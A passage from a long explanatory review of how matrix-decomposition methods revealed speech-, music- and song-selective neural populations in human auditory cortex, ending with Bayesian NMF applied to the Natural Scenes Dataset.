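The team stopped at six components because predictions of left-out data improved up to six principal components and then got worse, according to slides from Norman-Haignere's 2018 talk, *Revealing functional organization by modeling fMRI responses to natural stimuli*. Additional components mostly fitted noise that did not recur from one scan to the next.

The six components may represent more than six neural populations in auditory cortex, because a single component could contain several. The decomposition would merge two kinds of neuron that always occurred together in the same proportions, however different their responses were. According to the McGovern Institute's *Music in the brain* (2015), the team was looking for separate populations within the music component that might respond to rhythm, melody and beat.

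The table lists the components in the paper's order, from the one that standard acoustic measures explain best to the one they explain least. The example sounds for the first four come from Norman-Haignere's slides.

| Component | Strongest responses | Main location | Correlation between scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low frequencies (cello, piano) | Low-frequency part of primary auditory cortex | 0.94 |
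| 2 | High frequencies (scratching, tooth-brushing) | High-frequency part of primary auditory cortex | 0.88 |
| 3 | Rapid changes over time (typing, chopping food) | Behind primary auditory cortex, near its border | 0.70 |
| 4 | Pitch (violin, trumpet) | In front of primary auditory cortex, near its border | 0.93 |
| 5 | Speech | To the side of primary auditory cortex | 0.98 |
| 6 | Music | In front of and behind primary auditory cortex | 0.92 |

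(One sentence in the paper swaps the locations of components 3 and 4, but its discussion and the slides agree on the positions given here.)

Components 1 and 2 provide a useful test of the method because tonotopy was the one feature of auditory cortex that researchers already knew well. The team also mapped tonotopy in the usual way, by playing pure tones. The voxels with large weights for the two components overlapped the low- and high-frequency areas on that map, even though the algorithm had no information about frequency or location. The two components' response profiles were not strongly opposed, so the algorithm could separate them instead of treating them as two ends of a single component.

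The weights of all six components fell in similar places across the ten participants (p < 0.001), which would be unlikely if the components were accidents of the factorization. All six appeared in both hemispheres with no significant difference between left and right, though the music component leaned slightly to the left (p = 0.055).

The response profiles were also fairly stable when the researchers repeated the analysis on random subsets of 100 sounds. For every component, the median correlation with the original profile was above 0.95. However, a random subset contains roughly the same proportions of speech, music and noise as the full set. The test therefore shows that the components did not depend on a few particular recordings, but it does not show that a very different selection of sounds would produce the same six.

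Component 5 responded to speech whether or not the listeners could understand it. Its strongest responses were all to speech, and it responded at least as strongly to foreign speech as to English, even after the researchers excluded languages that a listener had studied. Its next strongest responses were to songs with lyrics. It responded more to laughing, crying and other human and animal calls than to sounds without a voice, but much less than to speech.

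This pattern suggests that the component reflects a stage of processing between sound and meaning, perhaps one that deals with syllables or the individual sounds of speech. Earlier studies found areas in about the same place that seemed to prefer voices. The weak response to laughing and crying suggests that speech mainly drives this component, although it could still carry information about who is speaking.

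Surprisingly, Component 6 responded most strongly to music. Listeners had classed 28 of the 30 sounds that produced its strongest responses as music, and the other two, wind chimes and a ringtone, are also melodic. It responded weakly to other sounds, including those with a clear pitch, such as speech.

### Ruling out simpler acoustic explanations

A preference for music could easily be a preference for some acoustic property that music tends to have. For example, the four sounds that drove the pitch component most strongly were all music: a violin, a trumpet, a bluegrass recording and a big band. The low-frequency component also responded strongly to several instruments.

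To test this, the team described each sound by its acoustics and by its category. For the acoustic description, they passed the sound through a model of the cochlea, the organ in the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies. They measured the energy in six frequency bands, then the strength of the sound's temporal and spectral modulations. Temporal modulation is fluctuation over time, which is fast in typing and slow in a held note. Spectral modulation is variation across frequencies, such as the closely spaced harmonics of a violin. For the category, at least 30 online listeners sorted each sound into one of 11 categories, and the team used the most popular choice.

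The acoustic measures accounted for 86%, 76%, 68% and 67% of the explainable variation (the part not due to noise) in components 1 to 4, and adding the categories improved the fit very little. In the speech and music components, the categories accounted for more than 80% of the explainable variation, significantly more than the acoustic measures did (p < 0.001), and adding the acoustic measures improved the fit only a little.

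This is good evidence against the particular measures the team used. But they averaged each measure over the full two seconds, which discards the order of events. A melody played backwards would have very similar averages to the original. The music component might therefore follow a longer acoustic pattern that these averages miss. *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* later used the same six components to study responses to synthetic sounds that matched natural ones on similar measures.

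In the 2015 study, eight of the ten listeners heard new two-second clips of speech and music, both intact and scrambled. The speech was in German, except for one listener who had studied German and heard Russian instead. The music came from big-band recordings. To scramble a clip, the researchers cut it into 30-millisecond pieces and reordered them so that the changes from one piece to the next resembled those in the original. The resulting "sound quilt" keeps the brief details of speech or music but loses anything that depends on a longer sequence.

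The researchers did not run a new decomposition. They kept the voxel weights from the first experiment, W, and calculated the component responses that best explained the new voxel data, D₂:

R₂ = D₂Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹

This is ordinary least squares with known weights and unknown responses. Because the weights were fixed, the algorithm could not rearrange the components to fit the new sounds.

The speech component responded more to intact speech than to scrambled speech (t(7) = 7.24, p < 0.001), and the music component responded more to intact music than to scrambled music (t(7) = 6.05, p < 0.001). Scrambling made little difference to the other four components. Scrambling disrupted melody and rhythm together, so the experiment can't show which longer patterns matter.

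The effects of scrambling were concentrated in the two components that the researchers had already labelled speech and music, which also gives some support to the choice of axes. If the algorithm had stopped at the wrong rotation, so that the supposed pitch component contained part of the true music component, scrambling music should have reduced the response of both components.

These findings bear on an old argument about whether the brain has mechanisms specific to music. In the lecture, Kanwisher cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's description of music as "auditory cheesecake", a treat that stimulates mechanisms which exist for other reasons. A population of neurons that responds to music and hardly at all to speech is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of that idea. The selectivity could still develop through years of listening, and Kanwisher told the McGovern Institute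 that it does not imply an innate system. Her co-author Josh McDermott cautioned against calling the area the seat of music in the brain, because there was "a lot of the brain that we didn't even look at".

### Why earlier studies missed the music response

Researchers had looked for music selectivity before without finding clear evidence of it. Unpublished work from the McDermott Lab had also failed to find it, according to a project page from the lab. There were hints, such as patients who lost part of their ability to perceive music after damage to a small brain area. But most scanning experiments had tested only a few kinds of sound, which makes it hard to tell a response to music from a response to pitch.

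Norman-Haignere and colleagues suspected that the voxels were also part of the problem. To test this, they analyzed their own data in the standard way. Using the first session, they selected the 10% of voxels in each person whose response was most significantly greater for music than for other sounds, after controlling for the acoustic measures. They then examined how those voxels responded in the other sessions.

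The voxels' responses were graded, while the component's were nearly all-or-nothing, and acoustic measures explained the voxels' responses about as well as categories did. Scrambling the music reduced the voxels' response only slightly (t(7) = 4.82, p < 0.01), a significantly smaller effect than in the component. From these voxels alone, one could reasonably have concluded that the area responds to some acoustic property common in music. Choosing the top 5% or 15% of voxels gave similar results.

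The same search worked much better for speech. The most speech-selective voxels had a clear preference for speech that acoustic measures could not explain, which helps account for the many earlier reports of speech areas.

To measure how much the components overlapped, the researchers divided each voxel's weight for one component by the total size of its weights for all six:

uᵢ / Σⱼ|uⱼ|

A voxel that reflects only one component scores 1. For each component, the team used two sessions to select the 10% of voxels with the most significant weights and a third to score those voxels, so that noise in the selection would not inflate the scores. The average was 0.70 for speech and 0.49 for music. In the music voxels, another 0.20 came from the pitch component, which partly overlaps the music component in front of primary auditory cortex.

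A score of 0.49 is within the range of the other four components, 0.30 to 0.57, and researchers had found tonotopy long before anyone used this method. Overlap probably obscured the music response more because the music component was mixed with the pitch component, which responds to many sounds that are not music, including speech. A voxel that contains both components will also respond to speech, which makes the contrast that would identify it as musical much weaker.

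No voxel in the data was as selective as the music component, so the component's near all-or-nothing profile is an inference that depends on the model being right. With slightly different axes, the component would have included some response to speech. Checking the inference requires a measurement that doesn't rely on the factorization, and Kanwisher mentions in the lecture that electrodes on the surface of patients' brains had begun to provide one.

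## Later tests of the music component and the discovery of a song component

Before the electrode results appeared, two fMRI studies had already tested the music component, one with new sounds and the other with new listeners.

### Synthetic sounds with the same acoustics

The 2015 study compared how well acoustic measures and category labels predicted each component. This is a fairly weak test because the acoustic properties of natural sounds are closely related to their categories. Speech fluctuates at roughly the rate of its syllables, and music fluctuates with its beat. A measure of these fluctuations can predict a voxel's response to speech even if the neurons respond to something else about speech.

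In *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018) avoided this problem by making pairs of sounds that are equivalent according to a standard acoustic model. The model splits a sound into frequencies, then passes the result through a bank of filters, each of which prefers particular temporal and spectral modulations. If a voxel's neurons behave like these filters, its response should be

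vᵢ = Σₖ zₖᵢ aₖ

where aₖ is the average activity of filter k over the length of the sound, and zₖᵢ is how much that filter contributes to voxel i.

Researchers usually test such a model by estimating the weights z from data. Norman-Haignere and McDermott instead altered noise step by step until every aₖ matched its value for a natural sound. Under the model, two sounds with the same values of aₖ should produce the same response in a voxel, whatever the voxel's weights are. If the responses differ, the model is wrong for that voxel.

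Nobody knows exactly how a filter's output translates into a firing rate, so the researchers matched the whole distribution of values that each filter's output takes over time in the original and synthetic sounds. The average firing rates then agree for any translation in which the rate at each moment depends only on the output at that moment. The researchers did not match the order of the values, so the synthetic sounds could differ a lot from the originals. The synthetic sounds lacked the individual sounds of speech and the melodies of music.

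Fifteen people heard 36 natural sounds and their synthetic versions. To compare a voxel's responses to the natural sounds, x, with its responses to the matched sounds, y, the researchers calculated a normalized squared error:

NSE = mean[(x − y)²] / (mean[x²] + mean[y²] − 2 mean[x] mean[y])

The denominator is the squared difference expected if the two sets of responses were unrelated. The error is therefore 0 when the two sounds in each pair produce identical responses and about 1 when the two sets of responses are unrelated.

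After correction for measurement noise, the error was close to 0 in primary auditory cortex and close to 1 in some voxels far from it. The error was larger outside primary cortex in both hemispheres of all eight people the researchers analyzed individually.

The researchers then calculated how the six components from 2015 responded to the new sounds. The errors were 0.55 for the music component and 0.45 for the speech component, compared with 0.06 to 0.26 for the other four. The music and speech components responded much more weakly to the synthetic sounds than to the natural ones, which is strong evidence that neither responds only to the acoustic properties in the model.

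Yet when the researchers used the same model in the usual way, estimating weights and predicting responses to natural sounds, its predictions were fairly accurate even outside primary cortex, so this method overstated how good the model was.

Acoustics still seem to explain part of the music response. The music component responded more to synthetic versions of music than to synthetic versions of other sounds (p < 0.001), though less than to real music.

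A mismatch also doesn't show what the neurons respond to instead. *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex*, which used the same kind of matched sounds, says so explicitly. Because the differences for speech and music were much larger outside primary auditory cortex than inside it, the paper argues that people's responses reflect a later stage of processing.

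Many of the people in the 2018 experiment had also taken part in the 2015 study, so the researchers could calculate the old components' responses to the new sounds. The experiment therefore shows that the music component generalizes to other sounds, but provides little evidence about whether it would appear in other people.

### Listeners with and without musical training

Boebinger and colleagues (2021) addressed that question in *Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training*. They scanned 20 people, ten with extensive musical training and ten with almost none. The listeners heard the original 165 sounds plus 27 more clips of music and drumming.

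The researchers decomposed each group's responses separately and found a music component in both groups. In the untrained group, its response profile and location were very similar to those of the 2015 component. This is better evidence than comparing average responses would have been, because the algorithm had to find the component from scratch.

Among the added clips, unfamiliar styles such as Balinese gamelan produced strong responses in the music component, and so did drum clips with rhythm but little melody. The drum clips suggest that rhythm can be enough for a strong response, which the 2015 scrambling experiment could not show. A drum roll and a cymbal crash in the original set had produced only weak responses, so percussion alone does not seem to be enough.

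These results rule out formal training as a requirement for music selectivity, but people without lessons have still heard a great deal of music. An artificial network can be trained without that exposure. *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks* reports that units with basic music selectivity can arise in networks without musical training. This makes it more plausible that music selectivity could be a by-product of learning about sound in general, although it doesn't show that human brains acquire it this way.

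### Recording from the surface of the brain

Both fMRI studies still relied on voxel decomposition to reveal a response that no single voxel showed clearly. In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) played the original 165 sounds to 15 patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for clinical reasons. Recording from these electrodes, called electrocorticography, measures electrical activity directly, with much better resolution in space and time than fMRI.

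Its main disadvantage is coverage. Medical needs determine where the electrodes go, so some patients had many in auditory cortex and others had few. The team kept 272 electrodes that responded consistently to the sounds, and 70 of them came from one patient.

For each electrode, the researchers tracked the signal's power between 70 and 140 cycles per second, a common indicator of nearby neural activity. They kept the full time course for three seconds after each sound began. This gave 75 time points for each of 165 sounds, or 12,375 numbers per electrode, compared with 165 per voxel in the 2015 study.

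The 2015 algorithm chose its axes from the distribution of weights across more than 10,000 voxels, and 272 electrodes are too few for that. The researchers had plenty of information about responses over time, so they put most of the constraints on those responses instead of on the weights.

They first examined the recordings. Positive responses accounted for more than 99.9% of the signal's strength, so ruling out negative responses seemed safe. The responses were also sparse, with a few large values and many small ones, and they changed smoothly over time, some more slowly than others.

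The model built in all three properties. It treated each electrode's time course, eᵢ(t), as a weighted sum of shared component time courses:

eᵢ(t) ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖ rₖ(t)

This is the same weighted sum as in voxel decomposition, with electrodes in place of voxels and time points in place of single responses. Each component time course came from a series of brief activations, aₖ(t), smoothed by a curve, hₖ(t):

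rₖ(t) = aₖ(t) ∗ hₖ(t)

The asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces each activation with a copy of the curve, scaled to the size of the activation, and adds the copies together. The algorithm learned a separate curve for each component. Each curve could rise and fall only once, which prevented it from adding oscillations of its own.

The algorithm then looked for non-negative weights and activations that minimized

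(1/IT) Σᵢ Σₜ [eᵢ(t) − Σₖ wᵢₖ rₖ(t)]² + (λ/KT) Σₖ Σₜ aₖ(t)

where I is the number of electrodes, T the number of time points and K the number of components. The first part measures how badly the model fits the data. The second part is a penalty on the total activation, which favours components that are silent most of the time, and λ sets how much this matters. Doubling the weights and halving the activations would reduce the penalty without changing the fit, so the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights.

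They chose K and λ by holding out 20% of the data and predicting it from the rest. Each held-out data point was one electrode's response to one sound. Predictions improved with more components, up to about 15. The model also predicted the held-out data better than four simpler versions, including ordinary NMF (p < 0.001).

### Ten reliable components

The researchers focused on ten of the 15 components. These also appeared in ordinary NMF, changed little when the model had 20 components, and explained responses in several patients. Four of the other five differed noticeably between the two methods, and one depended mainly on a single patient.

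| Component | Strongest response | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 15 | Speech | Middle of the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the side of the brain |
| 10 | Music, with or without singing | Front, middle and back of the same ridge |
| 11 | Music with singing | Near the speech and music responses, in the middle and front of the ridge |
| 4 | Voices, including sounds other than speech | Around the border of primary auditory cortex |
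| 7 | Pitch | Low-frequency parts of primary auditory cortex and areas in front of it |
| 2 | Low frequencies | Low-frequency part of primary auditory cortex |
| 6 | High frequencies | High-frequency part of primary auditory cortex |
| 3 | The start of nearly any sound | Back of auditory cortex |
| 14 | The end of a sound | Back of auditory cortex |

(The numbers reflect the overall size of each component's responses and weights. They do not correspond to the numbers in the 2015 study.)

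Several of these components resemble the earlier ones, but there were now two speech components instead of one. They responded at different moments within the same utterance, and one was tuned to higher frequencies than the other. The researchers suggest that they may respond to different classes of speech sound, such as low-frequency voiced sounds and high-frequency hisses. Averaged over time, their responses to the 165 sounds had a correlation of 0.91, so fMRI could hardly have distinguished them.

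Neither speech component responded much to vocal sounds other than speech, whereas the 2015 fMRI speech component had responded moderately to laughing and crying. A separate component now responded to voices of all kinds. The simplest explanation is that the 2015 component had combined some of the voice response with the speech response.

The music component was less clear than its fMRI counterpart because it also responded moderately to speech. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suspect that their algorithm had not fully separated the responses to music and speech. Music responses are prominent on the upper surface of the temporal lobe. fMRI could measure this whole area, while the electrodes were more precise but had limited coverage there.

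To map the components more fully, the researchers used fMRI data from 30 other people who had heard the same sounds. They averaged each electrode component's response over time, then calculated how much it contributed to each voxel's response. For matching components, the fMRI and electrode maps agreed about as well as the sparse electrode coverage allowed.

### Why song is not speech plus music

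The unexpected component, number 11, responded strongly to all 11 clips of music with singing and hardly at all to anything else, including speech and 21 clips of instrumental music.

A song contains both a voice and music, so it might produce a strong response wherever speech neurons and music neurons lie close together. A toy example shows the problem, with responses in arbitrary units.

| | Speech | Instrumental music | Sung music |
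|---|---|---|---|
| Speech population | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Music population | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrode with half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Song population | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mixed electrode responds twice as strongly to songs as to speech or instrumental music, even though no neurons prefer songs. However, its response to songs is no greater than its other two responses added together. Norman-Haignere and colleagues therefore required song selectivity to be super-additive:

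sung music > max(English speech, foreign speech) + instrumental music

Component 11 passed this test (p < 0.001). The researchers had also moved three sounds, including the drum roll and the cymbal crash, out of the instrumental category because they lacked clear musical structure. This made the test slightly stricter, since those sounds would have lowered the average response to instrumental music.

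An electrode could pass this test without a separate song population. If music neurons responded at 0.8 to instrumental music and 1 to songs, the mixed electrode would respond at 0.5 to speech, 0.4 to instrumental music and 1 to songs, which is super-additive. But this electrode would still respond substantially to speech and instrumental music, whereas component 11 barely responded to either. The researchers also tried to reconstruct component 11's response from the six fMRI components, using those components' measured responses to songs, and the reconstruction showed no song selectivity.

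A more likely explanation is that some neurons combine features of voices and music nonlinearly. For example, a neuron might respond only when both a melody and the resonances of a voice are present. Norman-Haignere and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. Component 11 took about 300 milliseconds to reach half its peak response, compared with 71 to 124 milliseconds for most of the acoustic components. This delay fits a later stage of processing.

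Online ratings from 188 people also showed no significant difference between the sung and instrumental clips in familiarity, musicality or likeability.

All the sung clips had instrumental backing, so the experiment did not separate singing from the more general combination of a voice and instruments. The label "song" may therefore be too narrow. Testing the component with unaccompanied singing, and with speech over background music, would be useful.

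### A test with different sounds

Ten of the patients also heard 36 new natural sounds and 36 synthetic ones with matched acoustics, each four seconds long. As in the 2015 scrambling experiment, the researchers kept the weights fixed and calculated the components' responses to the new sounds.

The speech, music and song components remained selective for their categories and responded much less to the synthetic sounds than to the original ones. The speech result also confirms that acoustic measures can predict a component's responses without fully explaining them. These measures had predicted more than 59% of the variance in each speech component's responses to the original sounds, yet synthetic sounds with matching acoustics produced only weak responses.

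This test is encouraging for songs, but the new set contained only two clips with singing. Component 11 responded to both and hardly at all to the new speech, the instrumental music or the synthetic versions of the songs. To test the difference between natural and synthetic songs, the researchers divided each clip into seven half-second segments. The natural version produced the larger response in all 14 comparisons (p < 0.01, sign test).

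That calculation treats the segments as independent, but segments of the same song are not. Counting each song once leaves two comparisons, and even a perfect result would then give a two-sided p-value of 0.5. The result is therefore more a successful check on two new songs than strong evidence about songs in general. The 11 sung clips in the original set provide better evidence about songs in general.

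### Evidence from single electrodes

The 2015 study inferred a response to music that was more selective than the response of any single voxel. If that response was real, a measurement that averages over fewer neurons should sometimes show it without decomposition.

The researchers therefore looked for selectivity in individual electrodes, using each patient's first and last runs to select electrodes and the other runs to test them. An electrode first had to respond at least two and a half times as strongly to some form of speech or music as to any other kind of sound. It then had to show a significant preference for speech or instrumental music, or a super-additive response to songs.

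| Preference | Electrodes | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 173 | 14 |
| Music | 11 | 4 |
| Song | 7 | 3 |

Every music and song electrode showed the same preference in the separate test data (p < 0.05 for each). These electrodes also responded much less to synthetic versions of their preferred sounds. This is probably the best evidence for the music response, because it does not depend on choosing the right axes.

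Electrode size also mattered. Some of the most music-selective electrodes were in a dense grid with contacts only a millimetre across, which fits the 2015 explanation that voxels obscured music selectivity by mixing it with other responses.

The counts in the table depend heavily on where doctors placed the electrodes, so they don't show that auditory cortex contains about 16 times as much speech-selective tissue as music-selective tissue.

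Uneven coverage could also explain why only three patients had song electrodes. These patients were among the four with the most sound-responsive electrodes, and they did not have unusual musical backgrounds. One reported no musical training, and the other two had taken four years of music classes at school.

The song electrodes were significantly less selective than component 11 (p < 0.001), so the component is still partly an inference, as the music component was in 2015. But the preference for song is now visible in the raw data, though more weakly than in the component.

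### What happens when data are removed

Because there were only seven song electrodes, a few recordings could have produced the whole result. Norman-Haignere and colleagues tested this by removing data and repeating the analysis.

The researchers also used a second method, which relied on labels showing which sounds were songs. It searched for a weighted sum of electrodes whose response was as close as possible to 1 for every song and 0 for every other sound. To avoid overfitting, they tested the weights on sounds they hadn't used to choose them. With the full dataset, this method found clear responses to speech, music and song.

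| Data removed | Blind decomposition | Label-guided method |
|---|---|---|
| The seven song electrodes | Nearly identical song component | Nearly identical song component |
| Any one patient | Song component found every time | Song component found every time |
| All three patients with song electrodes | No song component | Song component found |

The algorithm still found a clear song component without the seven song electrodes, even though no remaining electrode met the criteria for song selectivity. This result is the most informative because it shows that other electrodes contained weaker song responses, mixed with responses to speech and music, which the algorithm could combine.

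Removing three patients was a much harsher test because it eliminated 122 of the 272 electrodes. The researchers argue that the other 12 patients still showed song selectivity, since the label-guided method found it, and that the blind method had too little data to separate it.

That seems likely, though the label-guided result is not quite as strong as it looks. The method could subtract electrodes as well as add them, so it could create a song response that no population has. Suppose three populations respond to speech, instrumental music and songs as (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Then

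(1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 1)

The result of the subtraction responds only to songs, although none of the populations does. As a control, the researchers applied the same method to the six fMRI components and to standard acoustic measures, and found no song selectivity in either. Subtraction therefore does not produce a song response from just any set of auditory signals. The single electrodes are nevertheless more direct evidence, because their preference for songs is visible without subtraction.

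The blind method failed without those three patients, so the researchers could have confirmed song selectivity only if they had already thought to look for it. When a decomposition finds no component for a category, it may just have too little data, or data from the wrong places.

### What happened to the music component

Norman-Haignere and colleagues also tested whether the electrode components could explain the earlier fMRI results. If fMRI pools several finer responses, weighted sums of the electrode components should reproduce the fMRI components, but weighted sums of the fMRI components should not reproduce the electrode components.

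Weighted sums of the time-averaged responses of the 15 electrode components predicted more than 95% of the explainable variance in the fMRI speech and music components, using sounds left out when fitting the weights. No weighted sum of the six fMRI components could reproduce song selectivity, although part of this difference may come from having 15 components to combine instead of six.

When the researchers used all the original voxels instead of the six components, their predictions showed weak but significant super-additive selectivity for songs (p < 0.05). The six components explained most of the repeatable variation in the voxels but left out at least some of the song response. A decomposition can therefore fit the data well and still miss a distinctive response, particularly one that is weak or affects only a few of the stimuli.

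The fMRI music component now looks like a mixture, because electrodes detected one response to music in general and another almost exclusively to songs. The component itself responded strongly to music with and without singing, so "music" was still a reasonable label for the overall response, but it didn't show that part of the response required singing.

The finer measurements revealed a song population in addition to the broader music population, so song does not account for the whole music response. Eleven electrodes preferred instrumental music to every category without music. The label-guided method also found a component that responded to both instrumental and vocal music but not to speech.

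Smaller electrodes or a more varied collection of music might reveal further divisions within the music and song responses. Each electrode still pools the activity of many neurons, and the researchers do not know whether these responses depend on individual notes or on how notes form melodies and rhythms.

Later studies have adopted both descriptions. *Neural integration of musical and lyrical emotion* cites the song population as evidence that the brain does more than process words and melody separately. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) still uses the six fMRI components as targets for testing artificial audio networks. These targets suit comparisons with fMRI, but a network could reproduce the music component well without having a separate response to songs.

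### How separate are speech and music?

Some researchers dispute that music and speech have largely separate neural populations. *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks*, a 2024 study using electrodes inserted into the brain, found that the two mostly use shared resources.

Some of the disagreement is about terms. That study calls a response "selective" only if it is significant for one kind of sound and not for the other, and "preferred" if it occurs for both but is stronger for one. By this standard, electrode component 10 counts as music-preferred, since it also responds moderately to speech. Some of the 11 music electrodes might too, because the selection rule required a stronger response to music than to speech but did not rule out a response to speech.

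The stricter definition is clearer, but noisy data can keep a response from reaching significance, so a small or unreliable dataset could make neurons look more selective than they are. The definition also classifies the total response at an electrode, so an electrode that picks up one population of neurons responding to speech and another responding to music will look shared even though the neurons are separate.

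The more substantial disagreement is about methods. The 2024 study recommends using natural stimuli of realistic length and analyzing the full range of brain rhythms. The song study used two-second clips and analyzed only high-frequency activity. It could have missed responses that build up over a whole verse or appear in slower rhythms, and those responses might well overlap more. Its results are good evidence that some populations in auditory cortex distinguish speech, music and song, but they do not show that the brain as a whole processes the three separately.

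Newer evidence also suggests that the answer depends on the brain area. *Anatomically distinct cortical tracking of music and speech*, from 2025, looked for electrodes whose activity followed changes in a sound's loudness. The electrodes that followed music and those that followed speech partly overlapped around auditory cortex but differed elsewhere. Slow activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the front of the brain, followed speech but not music, while fast activity in parts of prefrontal and parietal cortex followed music but not speech. This tracking differs from category selectivity, since an area can follow the loudness of a sound without preferring that kind of sound.

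Another 2025 study, *Selective Attention Shapes Neural Representations of Complex Auditory Scenes*, used fMRI to measure responses to speech, instruments and animal sounds. Even when people attended to pictures instead of the sounds, areas towards the side of the brain responded more strongly to speech, while areas further in responded more strongly to instruments and animal sounds. These locations broadly matched the speech and music areas found in earlier work.

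The researchers made the instrument sounds from the pitch patterns of recorded speech, so the two categories had similar timing and basic acoustics. Simple acoustic differences are therefore less likely to explain the separation. But a spoken sentence's pitch pattern played on an instrument is not really music, so the areas further in may partly respond to instrumental sound or pitch, whether or not the notes form a tune.

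## A food component in responses to thousands of photographs

Khosla and colleagues applied the weighted-sum model, previously used for hearing, to vision. Vul and colleagues had already searched the ventral visual pathway without category labels, using 69 pictures, none of which showed food or written words. The new study used thousands of photographs per person that were not chosen to test for category selectivity.

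### The photographs and the scans

The data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a public collection of brain scans that Allen, St-Yves and colleagues built and described in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. They screened 14 people in the scanner, ranked them by the strength of their brain responses, their task performance and how still they kept their heads, and invited the top eight, who all accepted.

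The photographs came from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of everyday scenes with labeled objects that is widely used in computer vision. The plan was for each person to see 10,000 photographs three times each, in 40 sessions over a year. Of the photographs, 1,000 would be the same for everyone and 9,000 would be different for each person. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, with a one-second gap before the next. Participants reported whether they had seen it at any earlier point in the experiment, which gave them a reason to keep paying attention.

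Four people finished all 40 sessions. The other four completed 30 to 32, because of summer absences and the scheduled shutdown of the scanner. Together the eight participants saw 70,566 different photographs.

The scanner's strong magnet (7 tesla) allowed voxels of 1.8 millimetres, but single voxels were still noisy. Even after averaging over the three presentations, the photographs accounted for only about 36% of the variance in a typical visual voxel's responses. A component draws on thousands of voxels at once, so much of this noise averages out.

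To compare the size of datasets, Allen and colleagues multiply the number of trials by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio on each trial. NSD has 213,000 trials with a ratio of 0.260. The next largest collection of its kind, BOLD5000, has 18,870 trials with a ratio of 0.187. By this measure NSD is about 22 times as large.

### Four people for discovery and four for confirmation

Khosla and colleagues first found the food component in data from the four people who had finished every session. They then publicly registered their hypotheses and methods, and only then analyzed the other four people. For each person, they used only the photographs that person had seen all three times, which left 10,000 per person in the first group and 5,445 per person in the second. All eight people had seen 515 of these photographs three times.

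Registration is useful here because someone looking through the top pictures of twenty components will probably find a name for several of them. The researchers had committed to the food interpretation before they opened the second group's data. However, both groups saw photographs from the same collection in the same scanner, so the confirmation shows that the result holds for new people but leaves open whether it depends on the kind of photograph.

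### How Bayesian NMF works

Norman-Haignere and colleagues had put all their listeners' voxels into one matrix, which was possible because everyone heard the same sounds. People in the NSD saw mostly different photographs, so Khosla and colleagues gave each person a separate matrix, with a row for every photograph and a column for each of roughly 6,500 to 9,600 voxels in the ventral pathway. They factorized each matrix separately, which makes any agreement between people more convincing because the factorization didn't mix their data.

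They chose NMF over ICA mainly because ICA had produced components with large positive and negative parts. Non-negative methods had also worked well on a similar problem in calcium imaging, where the signals of neighbouring neurons overlap in the same pixels.

The model is the usual one with an explicit error term:

D = RW + E

Bayesian NMF adds assumptions about all three matrices on the right. Every entry of E is an independent draw from a Gaussian with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The entries of R and W follow exponential distributions:

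p(R) = ρ exp(−ρR) and p(W) = γ exp(−γW), for values of zero or more

Before the algorithm sees any data, zero is the most likely value for each entry, and larger values become steadily less likely. The constants ρ and γ set how quickly the probability falls. Multiplying these distributions by the Gaussian for the errors and taking the negative logarithm gives, apart from a constant, the quantity that the most probable R and W would minimize:

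(1/2σ²) Σ(D − RW)² + ρ ΣR + γ ΣW

The first term measures how badly the components fit the data, and the other two penalize large responses and large weights. Unlike the penalty in the song study, these penalties cover both matrices, so the overall size of the weights needs no separate limit.

A prior that favours small numbers doesn't guarantee the right axes. In the toy example from the start, the true populations had profiles of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.8, 0.2) for music, speech and noise. The false pair (2, 0.8, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2) is also non-negative and fits the two voxels equally well. With ρ and γ set to 1 and each component scaled as favourably as possible, the penalty is about 4.9 for the true pair and 4.6 for the false one, so the most probable answer would be wrong. Real data have thousands of voxels with very different mixtures, which should help, but the prior is still an assumption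 and the results need outside support.

The algorithm does not minimize this expression directly. It draws random samples of R, W and σ² in proportion to how probable they are. Suppose that it has provisional values for everything except one component's weight in one voxel. It subtracts the other components' contributions from that voxel's responses, which leaves a remainder e. If r is the component's response profile, the possible values of the missing weight follow a Gaussian with the part below zero cut off. Before the cut, its variance is σ²/(r·r) and its centre is

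μ = (r·e − γσ²) / (r·r)

Without the term γσ², this would be the ordinary least-squares estimate. The prior moves the estimate towards zero, and further when the data are noisy. The algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, draws a value from this distribution, goes on to the next entry, and keeps cycling through both matrices and the noise variance.

Marvi and colleagues used the same algorithm on four of the eight people and found that its components explained almost as much variance as PCA's. No linear decomposition with the same number of components can explain more variance than PCA, so requiring sparse, non-negative components reduced accuracy only slightly.

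Because the starting values are random, two runs on the same data can end with different components. So Khosla and colleagues ran the algorithm 50 times per person, with 20 components per run, and combined the results with a procedure from research on gene activity in single cells. From each person's 1,000 response profiles, they discarded those without close neighbours in other runs, sorted the rest into 20 clusters and took the median of each cluster. To get the voxel weights, they found the component in every run that best matched each median profile, rescaled its weights to add up to one, and averaged them across runs.

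The consensus procedure protects against chance errors in a single run, but it can't reveal a mistake that all 50 runs share, such as a wrong pair of axes that the priors favour.

### From twenty components to five

The number 20 came from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and charges for every extra parameter:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of parameters, n the number of data points and L the probability of the data under the fitted model. The preferred number of components is the one that gives the lowest value, which was between 15 and 20 in all eight people.

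To find components that people shared, the researchers compared response profiles on the photographs that everyone in a group had seen. With 20 components in each of four people, there are 160,000 ways to choose one component from each person. For each combination, they averaged the six pairwise correlations. They kept the combination with the highest average, removed its four components, and repeated the search on the rest.

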